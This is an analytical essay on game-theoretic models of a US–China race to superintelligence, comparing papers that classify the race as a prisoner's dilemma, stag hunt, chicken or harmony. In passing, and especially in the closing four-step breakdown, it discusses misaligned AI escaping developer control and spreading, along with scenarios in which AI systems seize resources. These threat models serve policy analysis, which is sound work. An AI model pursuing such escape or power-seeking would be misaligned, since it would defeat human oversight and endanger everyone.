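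They argue that loss of control is more likely if the same assumption holds. For one state to gain a decisive lead, AI would have to improve abruptly, perhaps because AI systems had taken over AI research. If progress were slow, rivals could keep up or attack the project before it was complete. Abrupt progress leaves little time to invent new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. Racing makes this worse by taking resources away from research on control.

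Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. Their argument is therefore convincing only to someone who believes AI would give a decisive advantage. A sceptic who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy can reject the argument, although by their reasoning the sceptic also has little reason to race.

They describe two other dangers. A rival that fears defeat may attack the project, even if the rival has no AI project of its own. If the project succeeds and its builders keep control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over everyone else, which endangers the racing state's own citizens. Of the three dangers, only loss of control can start inside one project and reach every state without anyone else doing anything.

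Their conclusion that the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, depends on their assumption that states would race only to stop a rival from dominating them. Winning then brings only safety, so a state whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing and takes on some risk, which puts T below R whenever c1 is above zero. In the previous section's model, where winning was a prize in itself, c1 had to exceed 10% for T to fall below R when d was 9. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake would still be tempted to race when its rival holds back.

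Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to build it and estimates a 10% chance of losing control. It estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

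The example depends on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Suppose China would also lose control 10% of the time. If the United States stops, it then faces a 2% chance of catastrophe and an 18% chance of defeat, compared with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds. If only these two outcomes matter, stopping is better once catastrophe is more than 2.25 times as bad as defeat, so a moderate preference for defeat over extinction is enough to reverse the decision.

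In the original version, the United States should stop only if it is more than 90% confident that China will not build. This is in tension with Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect. That claim relies on mutual restraint being worth much more than a mutual race, as it is in their payoff table.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
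| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The table probably lists the payoffs in the wrong order. The text describes a game in which a player should defect if the other defects. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the table makes cooperation the best choice in both cases, because it earns 10 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. That game is a form of harmony, in which trust is irrelevant. The table matches the text only if the column player's payoff comes first, so that cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting against a cooperator earns 2.

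With the column player's payoff first in the table, a player should cooperate if the other is more than about 11% likely to cooperate. In the numerical example, the threshold is 90%. Although both games are stag hunts, weak monitoring would be enough for the payoffs in the table but not for those in the example. How much verification a treaty needs depends on how bad it is to be the only one that holds back.

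### When only the winner's AI matters

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, gives a formula for the point at which one game becomes another. The author was replying to two writers, one of whom was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in 2024 that arms control near superintelligence would be very unstable, because each side would want to break out and would fear that the other was about to.

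Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it. Ash therefore thought deterrence could work only if the probability of doom was "well north of 50%".

In the post's model, each state either builds superintelligence or does not. If neither builds it, nothing happens. If one does, that state wins unless its AI is misaligned, in which case both states are doomed. If both do, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI affects the outcome, because the author assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. If the first AI is aligned, it therefore protects the world from the second; otherwise everyone is doomed.

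This is the previous section's model with c1 equal to c2, because a second racer changes who is likely to win but not how likely the winner's AI is to be misaligned. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at the same risk as before, 1/(1 + d), which is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if doom were exactly as bad as winning is good.

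The model also addresses Ash's point about retaliation. The paper compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff in which each side would suffer more by striking than by refraining, provided the other side refrains. The rival's surviving weapons deter an attack in the standoff, but in the AI race the danger from a state's own machine deters it, so the rival doesn't need to be able to retaliate.

The switching point doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because a state deciding whether to race against a rival that holds back only compares winning and doom with nothing happening. But the worse losing is, the more confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint. With the risk at 20% and d at 9, that confidence rises from 44% to about 71% if losing is five times as bad as winning is good. Ash's worry therefore makes restraint harder to achieve, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's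 dilemma.

A reader of the post objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, since the winner would control the resources of the reachable universe. Equal stakes would bring the switching point back to 50%. The reader doubted that governments reason this way, but added that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The objection is serious because the formula's result depends entirely on d, and two leaders can reasonably disagree about its value.

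The model has a further exception for a state that expects to win. A state that would win nine races out of ten prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint when the risk is low enough. If losing is as bad as winning is good and d is 9, this happens when the risk is below about 8%. Such a state would refuse a treaty even if it were certain its rival would comply, so verification couldn't help.

Another reader proposed a game called "Doomsday", in which any attempt to build superintelligence is a disaster for both sides. The author replied that this game is harmony, and that it arises in the model only if doom is certain, but then accepted that harmony could cover much more of the range if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom.

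The yielding test shows how much more. Let p be the chance that a racer's AI is misaligned, and let k be the chance that a loser's misaligned AI causes doom when the winner's is aligned. The second racer then adds p(1 − p)k to the risk, and yielding to a racer pays when

p > 1/(k·d).

With d at 9, harmony begins at a risk of about 11% if k is 1, and at about 22% if k is one half. If k is below one ninth, harmony never occurs. Chicken doesn't occur for any value of k, because 1/(k·d) is always above 1/(1 + d), so yielding becomes worthwhile only at risks where racing alone is no longer tempting. A crux is therefore whether a safe first superintelligence would contain the danger from later ones. The post assumes that it would, and makes no detailed argument that a single misaligned AI could cause doom.

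### A pause that can still win

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, which Edward Roussel and colleagues released in May 2026, drops the assumption that a cautious state always loses. Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions, which slow it down, but it can still win. The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so if a racer wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

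A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. W measures the winner's advantage, so when it is 1 the loser gets nothing. If s is a state's own safety level and s′ is its rival's, the state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)·C] + (chance of losing) × [s′·(1 − W) − (1 − s′)·C].

Each bracket uses the winner's safety level, so a system that comes second can't cause harm. Roussel and colleagues assume that a catastrophe harms both states, reasoning that loss of control threatens both the developer and the rival. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers and do not argue independently that one project could do so much damage.

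The winner also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on σ (sigma), called technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight advantage in capability or speed almost decides the race. When it is large, the outcome is closer to a coin toss. If the states are equally capable, a racer beats a pausing rival with probability 1/(1 + e^(−B)), where B is (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1 and s at 0.85, B is 1.5 and the racer wins about 82% of the time. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, so the overall risk is about 12.3% when one state races and 15% when both do.

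The preprint derives two thresholds for C. For equally capable states, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1,

and should pause against a racing rival if

C > s·W(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, the thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race when C is below 1.6. Between the two thresholds, each state does best by matching its rival, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The payoffs for three values of C illustrate these changes.

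| C | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony |

R stays at 0.5 because a mutual pause in this model is a slower, perfectly safe race that each state wins half the time. A real moratorium might produce no winner for decades, and careful development might still go wrong. The assumption of perfect safety favours restraint. The model also gives a pausing state an 18% chance of beating a racer, which makes unilateral restraint look better than it would if the pausing state stopped development.

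C is on a different scale from the previous section's d, which measured catastrophe against a value of zero for mutual restraint, the middle outcome. When W is 1, d equals 2C + 1, so the two thresholds are at d values of about 4.2 and 18.7. A government with a d of 9 would be in the stag hunt, as it would be in the LessWrong model at a risk of 15%.

The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If σ rises to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a smaller advantage. If W falls to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. A government can therefore start to favour a pause without becoming more afraid of AI, if it comes to believe that cutting corners wouldn't help much or that losing would be tolerable.

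Of the researchers' four strategic "worlds", Safe Harmony corresponds to the harmony game and Trust to the stag hunt. In Preemption, both states race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma and some unequal contests in which the leader would pause if the other state did, but the other state races regardless.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state has a large lead. Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, σ is 0.1, W is 1 and C is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The weaker state races because doing so raises its chance of winning from about 12% to 38%. This creates a catastrophe risk of about 5.7%, all of it from the weaker state.

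In the previous section's example of unequal rivals, the stronger state raced and the weaker one held back. Holding back meant certain defeat in that example, whereas here a leader that pauses still wins about 62% of the time. Whether the leader or the state behind is the cautious one depends on how much of its lead the leader would keep if it paused.

For the game to be chicken, C would have to be below the threshold for a mutual pause and above the threshold for pausing against a racer. Since the second threshold would then have to be lower than the first, the formulas give the condition

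s·e^((1 − s)/σ) < 1.

With s at 0.85, the condition holds only if σ is above about 0.92. The preprint plots results for σ of 0.1 and 0.2, which are far below that. W and the capability gap don't affect the condition, because they multiply both thresholds equally.

Even a very high σ wouldn't produce a realistic game of chicken. Whenever the condition holds, the threshold for a mutual pause is below zero, so C would have to be negative, making a catastrophe a benefit. For equally capable states, this is because a lone racer wins more than half the time and so creates more than half the risk of a mutual race. The second racer therefore adds less danger than the first, whereas chicken requires it to add more.

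Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race might go on to build its own superintelligence. Their model can be adjusted to include this by giving every racer's system a separate 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, whether or not it finishes first. With equal states, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold for a mutual pause then falls from 1.6 to about 1.3, and the threshold for pausing against a racer falls from 8.9 to about 1.6. Almost all of the stag hunt range becomes harmony. In the original model, the need for trust between states comes mainly from the assumption that a losing racer's AI is harmless.

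### RAND's cost of acceleration

The title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, seems to contradict the LessWrong post. The report models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, below one half.

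If either country accelerates, both incur a cost c, which represents the shared dangers of a rushed AGI, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The cost is the same whether one or both accelerate, and it is zero if both keep to the baseline. The researchers assume that faster development increases the risk for everyone, and do not try to establish how one project could harm both countries.

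Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. A country that accelerates against a baseline rival then raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, a gain of 2. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

| c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 100 | −92 | 6 | −94 | −96 | Stag hunt |

If the cost is less than 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is more than 2, each prefers the baseline when the other chooses it, and the report calls this a coordination game. But however large the cost, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because the rival has already brought the full cost on both and joining in gains 2. RAND's model therefore never reaches harmony under its main assumptions. The model in the preprint by Roussel and colleagues does, because a state that pauses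 in that model lowers the risk somewhat.

The RAND report and the LessWrong post use nearly the same structure and find the same two games, but they differ in emphasis and numbers. Abraham and colleagues stress that governments will be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma if they see a first-mover advantage greater than the risk. The LessWrong author thinks that anyone who takes extinction seriously will see a risk large enough to avoid the dilemma. Each title is true only on one side of a threshold.

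According to an appendix to the RAND report, chicken could arise if the baseline country were more likely to be first and either B exceeded A or c were negative. The payoff formulas don't quite support this. For chicken, the gain from accelerating, before counting c, must be greater than c when the rival keeps to the baseline and negative when the rival accelerates. In the model this gain is the same in both cases, so it can meet both conditions only if c is negative, whatever the values of A, B and x. Abraham and colleagues rightly regard a negative cost as implausible, so the correction strengthens their case against chicken.

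They also consider a race over many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose the countries face the prisoner's dilemma above, with c at 1, and each commits to one pace. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, mutual restraint is stable when a country earns at least about 0.11 more per round by keeping to the baseline than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 1 more. Restraint is easier when AGI seems distant, because immediate returns then matter more relative to the prize.

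If the countries can respond to each other's past choices, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works only if each can detect the other's acceleration, so verification matters even when the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the highest growth but both states sabotage each other. It finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition worse. Adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Like the earlier RAND report, it suggests that shared danger makes cooperation more likely, though it places more weight on conflict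 between the states.

### What the models assume about the second racer

The accounts agree that a single racer can be dangerous to everyone, but they differ in how they treat a second one.

| Account | Who can cause the catastrophe | Who bears it | Danger added by a second racer | Game | Is the premise argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, thin ice | Any racer | Everyone | Left open | Left open, possibly harmony | Argued briefly |
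| Katzke and Futerman | Any racer | Everyone | More pressure to neglect safety, with no figure | Stag hunt | Argued from the racers' own assumptions |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | The racer that finishes first | Both states | None | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt | Assumed |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* | A racer that wins | Both states | From 12.3% to 15% for equal states at σ = 0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or harmony for equal states | Assumed, with the size of the risk from surveys |
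| Abraham and colleagues | Either country, by accelerating | Both countries | None | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt | Assumed |

The three mathematical models rule out chicken whatever the cost of catastrophe, as long as it is a cost. The researchers set up the race so that the second racer adds either no danger or less than the first, and none of them offers evidence for this. The models therefore show that chicken is the wrong game if a second racer adds little danger, but they don't establish whether it does.

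Abraham and colleagues say that their results would change if two accelerating countries were more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. In the example with A at 10, B at 2 and x at 25%, suppose the first country to accelerate lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, as before, and the second lowers them by a further 3. P falls from 5 to 2 while S remains 3, so a country does better to hold back if its rival accelerates. Accelerating alone is still worth 7, more than the 6 from mutual restraint, so the game is chicken. If the first country to accelerate also lowers both payoffs by 3, accelerating alone is worth only 5 and the game is harmony. In this example, the game is chicken only if the first country to accelerate lowers both payoffs by less than 2 and the second lowers them by more than a further 2.

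## Whether a second racer adds to the danger or reduces it

If the only danger is that each project might fail independently, the AI race is not a game of chicken. Anyone who thinks it is one therefore needs a reason why two rivals are more dangerous than two unconnected projects. Competition could make both careless, rivalry could lead to war, or their AI systems could together do harm that neither would do alone. But some people argue that a careful state makes the world safer by racing, because it might beat a reckless one.

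The extra danger needn't be enormous for the game to be chicken. With c1 at 5% and d at 9, c2 has to be above 15.6%. Suppose competition leads both projects to take fewer precautions. If either project's failure is enough for a catastrophe, c2 passes 15.6% once each project's risk rises from 5% to a little over 8%. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, its risk has to more than triple.

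### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first set out their race model with enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) and published it again in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest performance wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

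Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η (eta) is the enmity between the teams. When η is near 0, a team hardly cares who wins, and when η is 1, it dislikes its rival's victory as much as a disaster.

The teams' choices depend on what they know, and Armstrong and colleagues considered three conditions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later generalised the model and gave formulas for two states whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ (mu). If the better performance always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, the formulas reduce to three rules, with s never above 1:

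- If no state knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(2η).
- If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses s = capability/(1 + η).
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger state chooses s = gap/η, where the gap is its lead in capability, and the weaker state chooses 1 − η times that.

In the public case, the weaker state will cut its precautions until the risk of disaster makes winning worth no more to it than letting the stronger state win. The stronger state must then cut its own enough to stay ahead. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.1, the stronger state wins with a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster 90% of the time. With a gap of 1 or more, it can take every precaution and still win.

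Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster in each condition.

| μ | η | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Raising η makes the race more dangerous or leaves it the same, and so does lowering μ, because recklessness then does more than skill to decide the winner. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also raises the danger. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, but a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by doing so, and one that knows it is nearly tied has much to gain. The table partly supports this, since ignorance is always the safest condition. But making capabilities public helps in the rows where enmity is low,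 because a team that sees it is far behind may stop cutting corners.

Extra teams can also increase the danger, according to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level s = μ/(nη). If μ = 2 and η = 1, two teams take every precaution, three teams cause a disaster a third of the time, and five teams cause one 60% of the time.

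### When a rival causes the recklessness

In this model, one team's AI causes the disaster, but a team is reckless only if it has a rival. Without one, it would choose s = 1 and build its AI in perfect safety, because it would win anyway.

This makes c1 zero, as in the collision story, although a single project does all the damage. In the units of the earlier sections, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, so the difference between winning and losing is a fifth of the difference between winning and catastrophe, which corresponds to an η of 0.2. With μ at 1, c2 is 44% if each state knows only its own capability and 19% if both capabilities are public. Both figures are above the 11% that chicken requires when c1 is zero, so the states are playing chicken if they decide whether to race before they learn their capabilities. With μ at 2, the 12% in the table is just high enough for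 chicken, but the 10% is too low, which makes that game a prisoner's dilemma.

So a person can believe that one project could destroy everyone and still be right to call the race a game of chicken, provided that a racer becomes careful once its rival drops out. Armstrong and colleagues get this result by assuming that a team can achieve perfect safety by going slowly. Nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligence, and if it isn't, c1 stays above zero even for the most patient developer.

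Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a race in which even a lone developer would take some risk. Two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger at any moment depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. They prove that competing firms advance the technology at least as far as one firm would if its rival had never started, and they also find an upper limit on how far they go.

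The two limits can be far apart, as an invented example illustrates. In this example, each firm's market share is proportional to e^t, where t is the time it has spent on development, and the rate of disaster is 0.1 times the leader's t. A firm whose rival never started would stop at about t = 1.6, after running a 12% risk of disaster. Two competing firms might continue until t = 5, after running a 71% risk. The second firm's presence could therefore make the first firm's project nearly six times as risky, even though the second firm's technology adds no danger of its own.

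Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop only if the other stops too. A firm that sees its rival stop has less to gain by continuing, so if both can observe each other perfectly, one firm's stopping leads the other to stop. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A state that yields therefore makes the world safer mainly by reducing its rival's incentive to race, which it can do only if the rival sees it yield.

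The racer might not calm down if its rival drops out, because it may have other rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If China stopped, American companies would still be competing with one another. A developer may also be reckless because it misjudges the danger. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of several actors to decide the outcome when any of them can act alone. A developer that thinks its system is safe won't take more care because a rival has dropped out. This kind of recklessness belongs in c1, and a second racer adds less to it.

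### When the loser's project is dangerous too

In the original model, the losing team's AI is harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that assumption in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where each may run several risky tests before either succeeds. The winner's precautions account for a share γ (gamma) of overall safety, and the loser's precautions account for the rest.

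When the loser's share of the safety grows, both states take fewer precautions. Suppose η is 1 and each state accounts for half of the safety. If neither state knows any capability, each chooses half the safety level it would have chosen if only the winner mattered, so with μ at 1 the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If each state knows its own capability, the chance rises from 67% to 83%. The loser's tests don't add a separate risk in these calculations, because the two shares always sum to one. When neither state knows any capability, the whole increase comes from the change in incentives. A state still bears all the lost speed from its own caution but gets only half the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, and it is the same problem as the island's dyke.

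They also drop the assumption that the better performance always wins. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners barely raises the chance of winning, and both states are more careful. They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the effect of secrecy. Khrushchev kept the real numbers hidden but boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it had already lost. The United States believed that it might be behind and built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The Soviet Union had four in 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates had been wrong.

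The danger also depends on who the second racer is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two rival states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to use it safely, which puts both at risk. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state waits until it has caught up, so it adds little danger at first. If the rivals are very hostile and the weaker one is not far behind, it deploys the technology before it can use it safely, hoping to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping a state in that position could therefore make the race safer, but helping one with no hope of winning could make it more dangerous.

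In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader stays close to the level that safety research allows, while a firm that is behind races to catch up. This does no harm because the follower isn't at the frontier. If AI risk works like this, c2 − c1 is near zero for a state that is far behind. That state gains almost no safety by stopping, although its progress may still tempt the leader to hurry.

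### War and systems that fail together

Rendall and colleagues see defeat, loss of control and war as the three dangers of a race to superintelligence, and they give several reasons why a race makes war more likely. Racing speeds up the automation of weapons, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Analysts can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win a war. A state that fears being overtaken may also start a preventive war. Taiwan makes all of this worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

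Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. The two leading countries are both nuclear powers, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more plausible if AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly, and they compare the risk a government might then accept with the one the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

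The effect of war on the game depends on what triggers it. Suppose each project has an independent 5% risk and that a race between the two states adds a 10% chance of a nuclear war as bad as losing control. Then c2, the risk when both race, rises from 9.75% to about 18.8%, and the game is chicken. But a state that has given up racing may be frightened enough to attack. If a lone racer faces the same 10% chance of war, c1, the risk when only one races, rises to 14.5%. The second racer then adds only about four percentage points, and the game is a stag hunt. The risk of war therefore supports treating the game as chicken only if yielding makes war less likely.

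The risk of losing control of AI also depends on the race. Rendall and colleagues argue that competition tempts each side to hurry and draws money and people away from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. All of these effects raise c2, even if each project could cause a catastrophe on its own.

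Several projects might instead cause the catastrophe together. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described disasters caused by interactions between AI systems built for different owners. In one of his scenarios, companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because their competitors do. The automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, and they use up resources that people need to live. No company could have caused this alone, and none can stop it by withdrawing.

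Of the arguments about AI, this one is most like the example of two cars on the road. One system alone is safe, so c1 could be zero while c2 is high. The scenario is speculative, though, and it doesn't quite match a contest between two governments, because many companies inside one country could produce it. A state might therefore hold back and still face the disaster. The racers to count would then be the competing AI systems, wherever their owners live.

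Rendall and colleagues suggest that even an aligned system might not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, because systems that don't seek power may lose influence to those that do. In that case the danger comes from a good project competing with a bad one, so a careful second racer wouldn't necessarily help.

### The case for a careful racer

The opposite argument is that a careful state should join the race so that a reckless one doesn't win it. Aschenbrenner made a version of this case in 2024, when he urged the United States to compete hard with China. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of its lead to get safety right. He argued that the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position.

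The argument is strong when the two projects differ in safety. Suppose a reckless state is racing with a 30% risk of catastrophe, a careful state's project would have a 10% risk, and d is 9. Suppose also that the first AI prevents any other from doing harm. If the careful state holds back, it loses 70% of the time and suffers a catastrophe the other 30%, so its expected payoff is −0.7 − 2.7 = −3.4.

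If the careful state joins with an even chance of finishing first, c2 is 20%, halfway between the two projects' risks. The state gets 0 if it wins, because the value of victory and the danger of its own AI cancel out, and −3.4 if it loses, as before. Its expected payoff is therefore −1.7, so it should join. With an 80% chance of winning, c2 falls to 14% and the payoff improves to about −0.7. In this case, the second racer reduces the danger.

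The advantage of joining depends on the careful state keeping its standards under competition. If the race makes both projects equally careless, each side's payoff is −9 times c2, and joining is worse than holding back once c2 is above about 38%. At that point, the careful state would be nearly four times as dangerous as it planned to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to expect movement in this direction. They assume that democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

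The benefit of joining also depends on the first AI containing the second. If either project could cause a catastrophe regardless of which finishes first, and their failures are independent, c2 is 37% even if neither side cuts corners. Joining is then worth about −3.3 to the careful state, compared with −3.4 for holding back, so almost all the benefit disappears.

Rendall and colleagues object to the political assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then to frighten or overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also give an American dictator the powers that Aschenbrenner feared China would gain. And a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has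 shown little concern for alignment.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply more generally in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing raises several risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. The last point matters most for the careful state, because the calculation above assumes the reckless rival will race whatever anyone does. If the careful state's restraint has more than a 50% chance of persuading the rival to stop, so that both get 0, then holding back is better.

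Whether restraint could persuade a rival to stop depends on why the rival is reckless. A state that knew its own project had a 30% risk would expect −2 from racing alone, so it would be glad to stop if it trusted the other side. If it wrongly thought the risk was 5%, it would expect 0.5 from racing alone, and neither trust nor a good example would change its mind, though better information about the danger might. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and recommend that states share what they learn about alignment. But according to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a risky technology safer can encourage states to take more risks with it, which may cancel out some or all of the gain.

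### Sabotage as a third choice

A state facing a reckless racer may want an alternative to yielding or joining the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to a decisive advantage, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that a race could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

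Sabotage is more attractive when yielding brings no safety. Suppose sabotage returns both states to mutual restraint half the time, and the rival keeps racing when it fails. Against the racer with a 30% risk, sabotage is worth −1.7 before counting retaliation, and yielding is worth −3.4. If retaliation could start a war as bad as losing control, sabotage would still be better than yielding as long as the chance of that war was below about 23%. In the collision story, where c1 is zero, yielding is worth −1, so a state would prefer sabotage only if the chance of war was below about 6%.

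A state that can't avoid the harm from a rival's project will therefore accept much more danger to stop it. The state can also join the race. For the careful state, joining is worth −1.7 too, so even a small chance of war makes sabotage the worse choice. Sabotage looks best to a state that has little hope of winning the race, or whose own project would be just as dangerous as its rival's.

The threat of sabotage could deter a rival from racing, but only if the sabotage would leave it worse off than if it had never started, for example by destroying expensive equipment. A rival that expects 0.5 from racing alone would still expect 0.25 if it faced an even chance of sabotage that merely stopped its project, so it would have reason to race. The sabotage also has to be feasible. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and their doubts about preventive war also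 apply to strikes on data centres. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that competitors might restrain each other without sabotage, because the threat of a return to racing can keep both sides to a safe pace. In their model, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low and restraint is the only one when it is high. At levels in between, either can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when a rival's progress takes longer to become visible, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. A government that relied on sabotage would have the same problem, since it would have to discover the rival's project in time to stop it.

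## Whether one project's loss of control would reach other states

A state's choice to yield to a reckless racer, join it or try to sabotage it depends on c1, the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. It is hard to judge as a single number because it covers everything from a mistake in one laboratory to the failure of every other country's defences. Splitting it into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree.

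### Four steps to a catastrophe

Four steps have to happen for one project to cause a catastrophe everywhere. The percentages are invented, and each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened.

1. Misalignment: the project builds a very capable but misaligned system (40%).
2. Loss of control: the system escapes its developers' control (50%).
3. Spread: the system acts beyond the developer's country (90%).
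4. Failed defence: no other state, company or AI system stops it (50%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives c1 = 9%. When catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing the race (d = 9), this is just below the 10% at which racing alone stops being tempting. In the next table, only the chance that defence fails changes.

| Chance that defence fails | c1 | T | S | Game if a second racer adds no risk |
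|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.2% | −0.62 | −2.30 | Stag hunt |
| 50% | 9% | 0.10 | −1.72 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.82 | −1.14 | Prisoner's dilemma |

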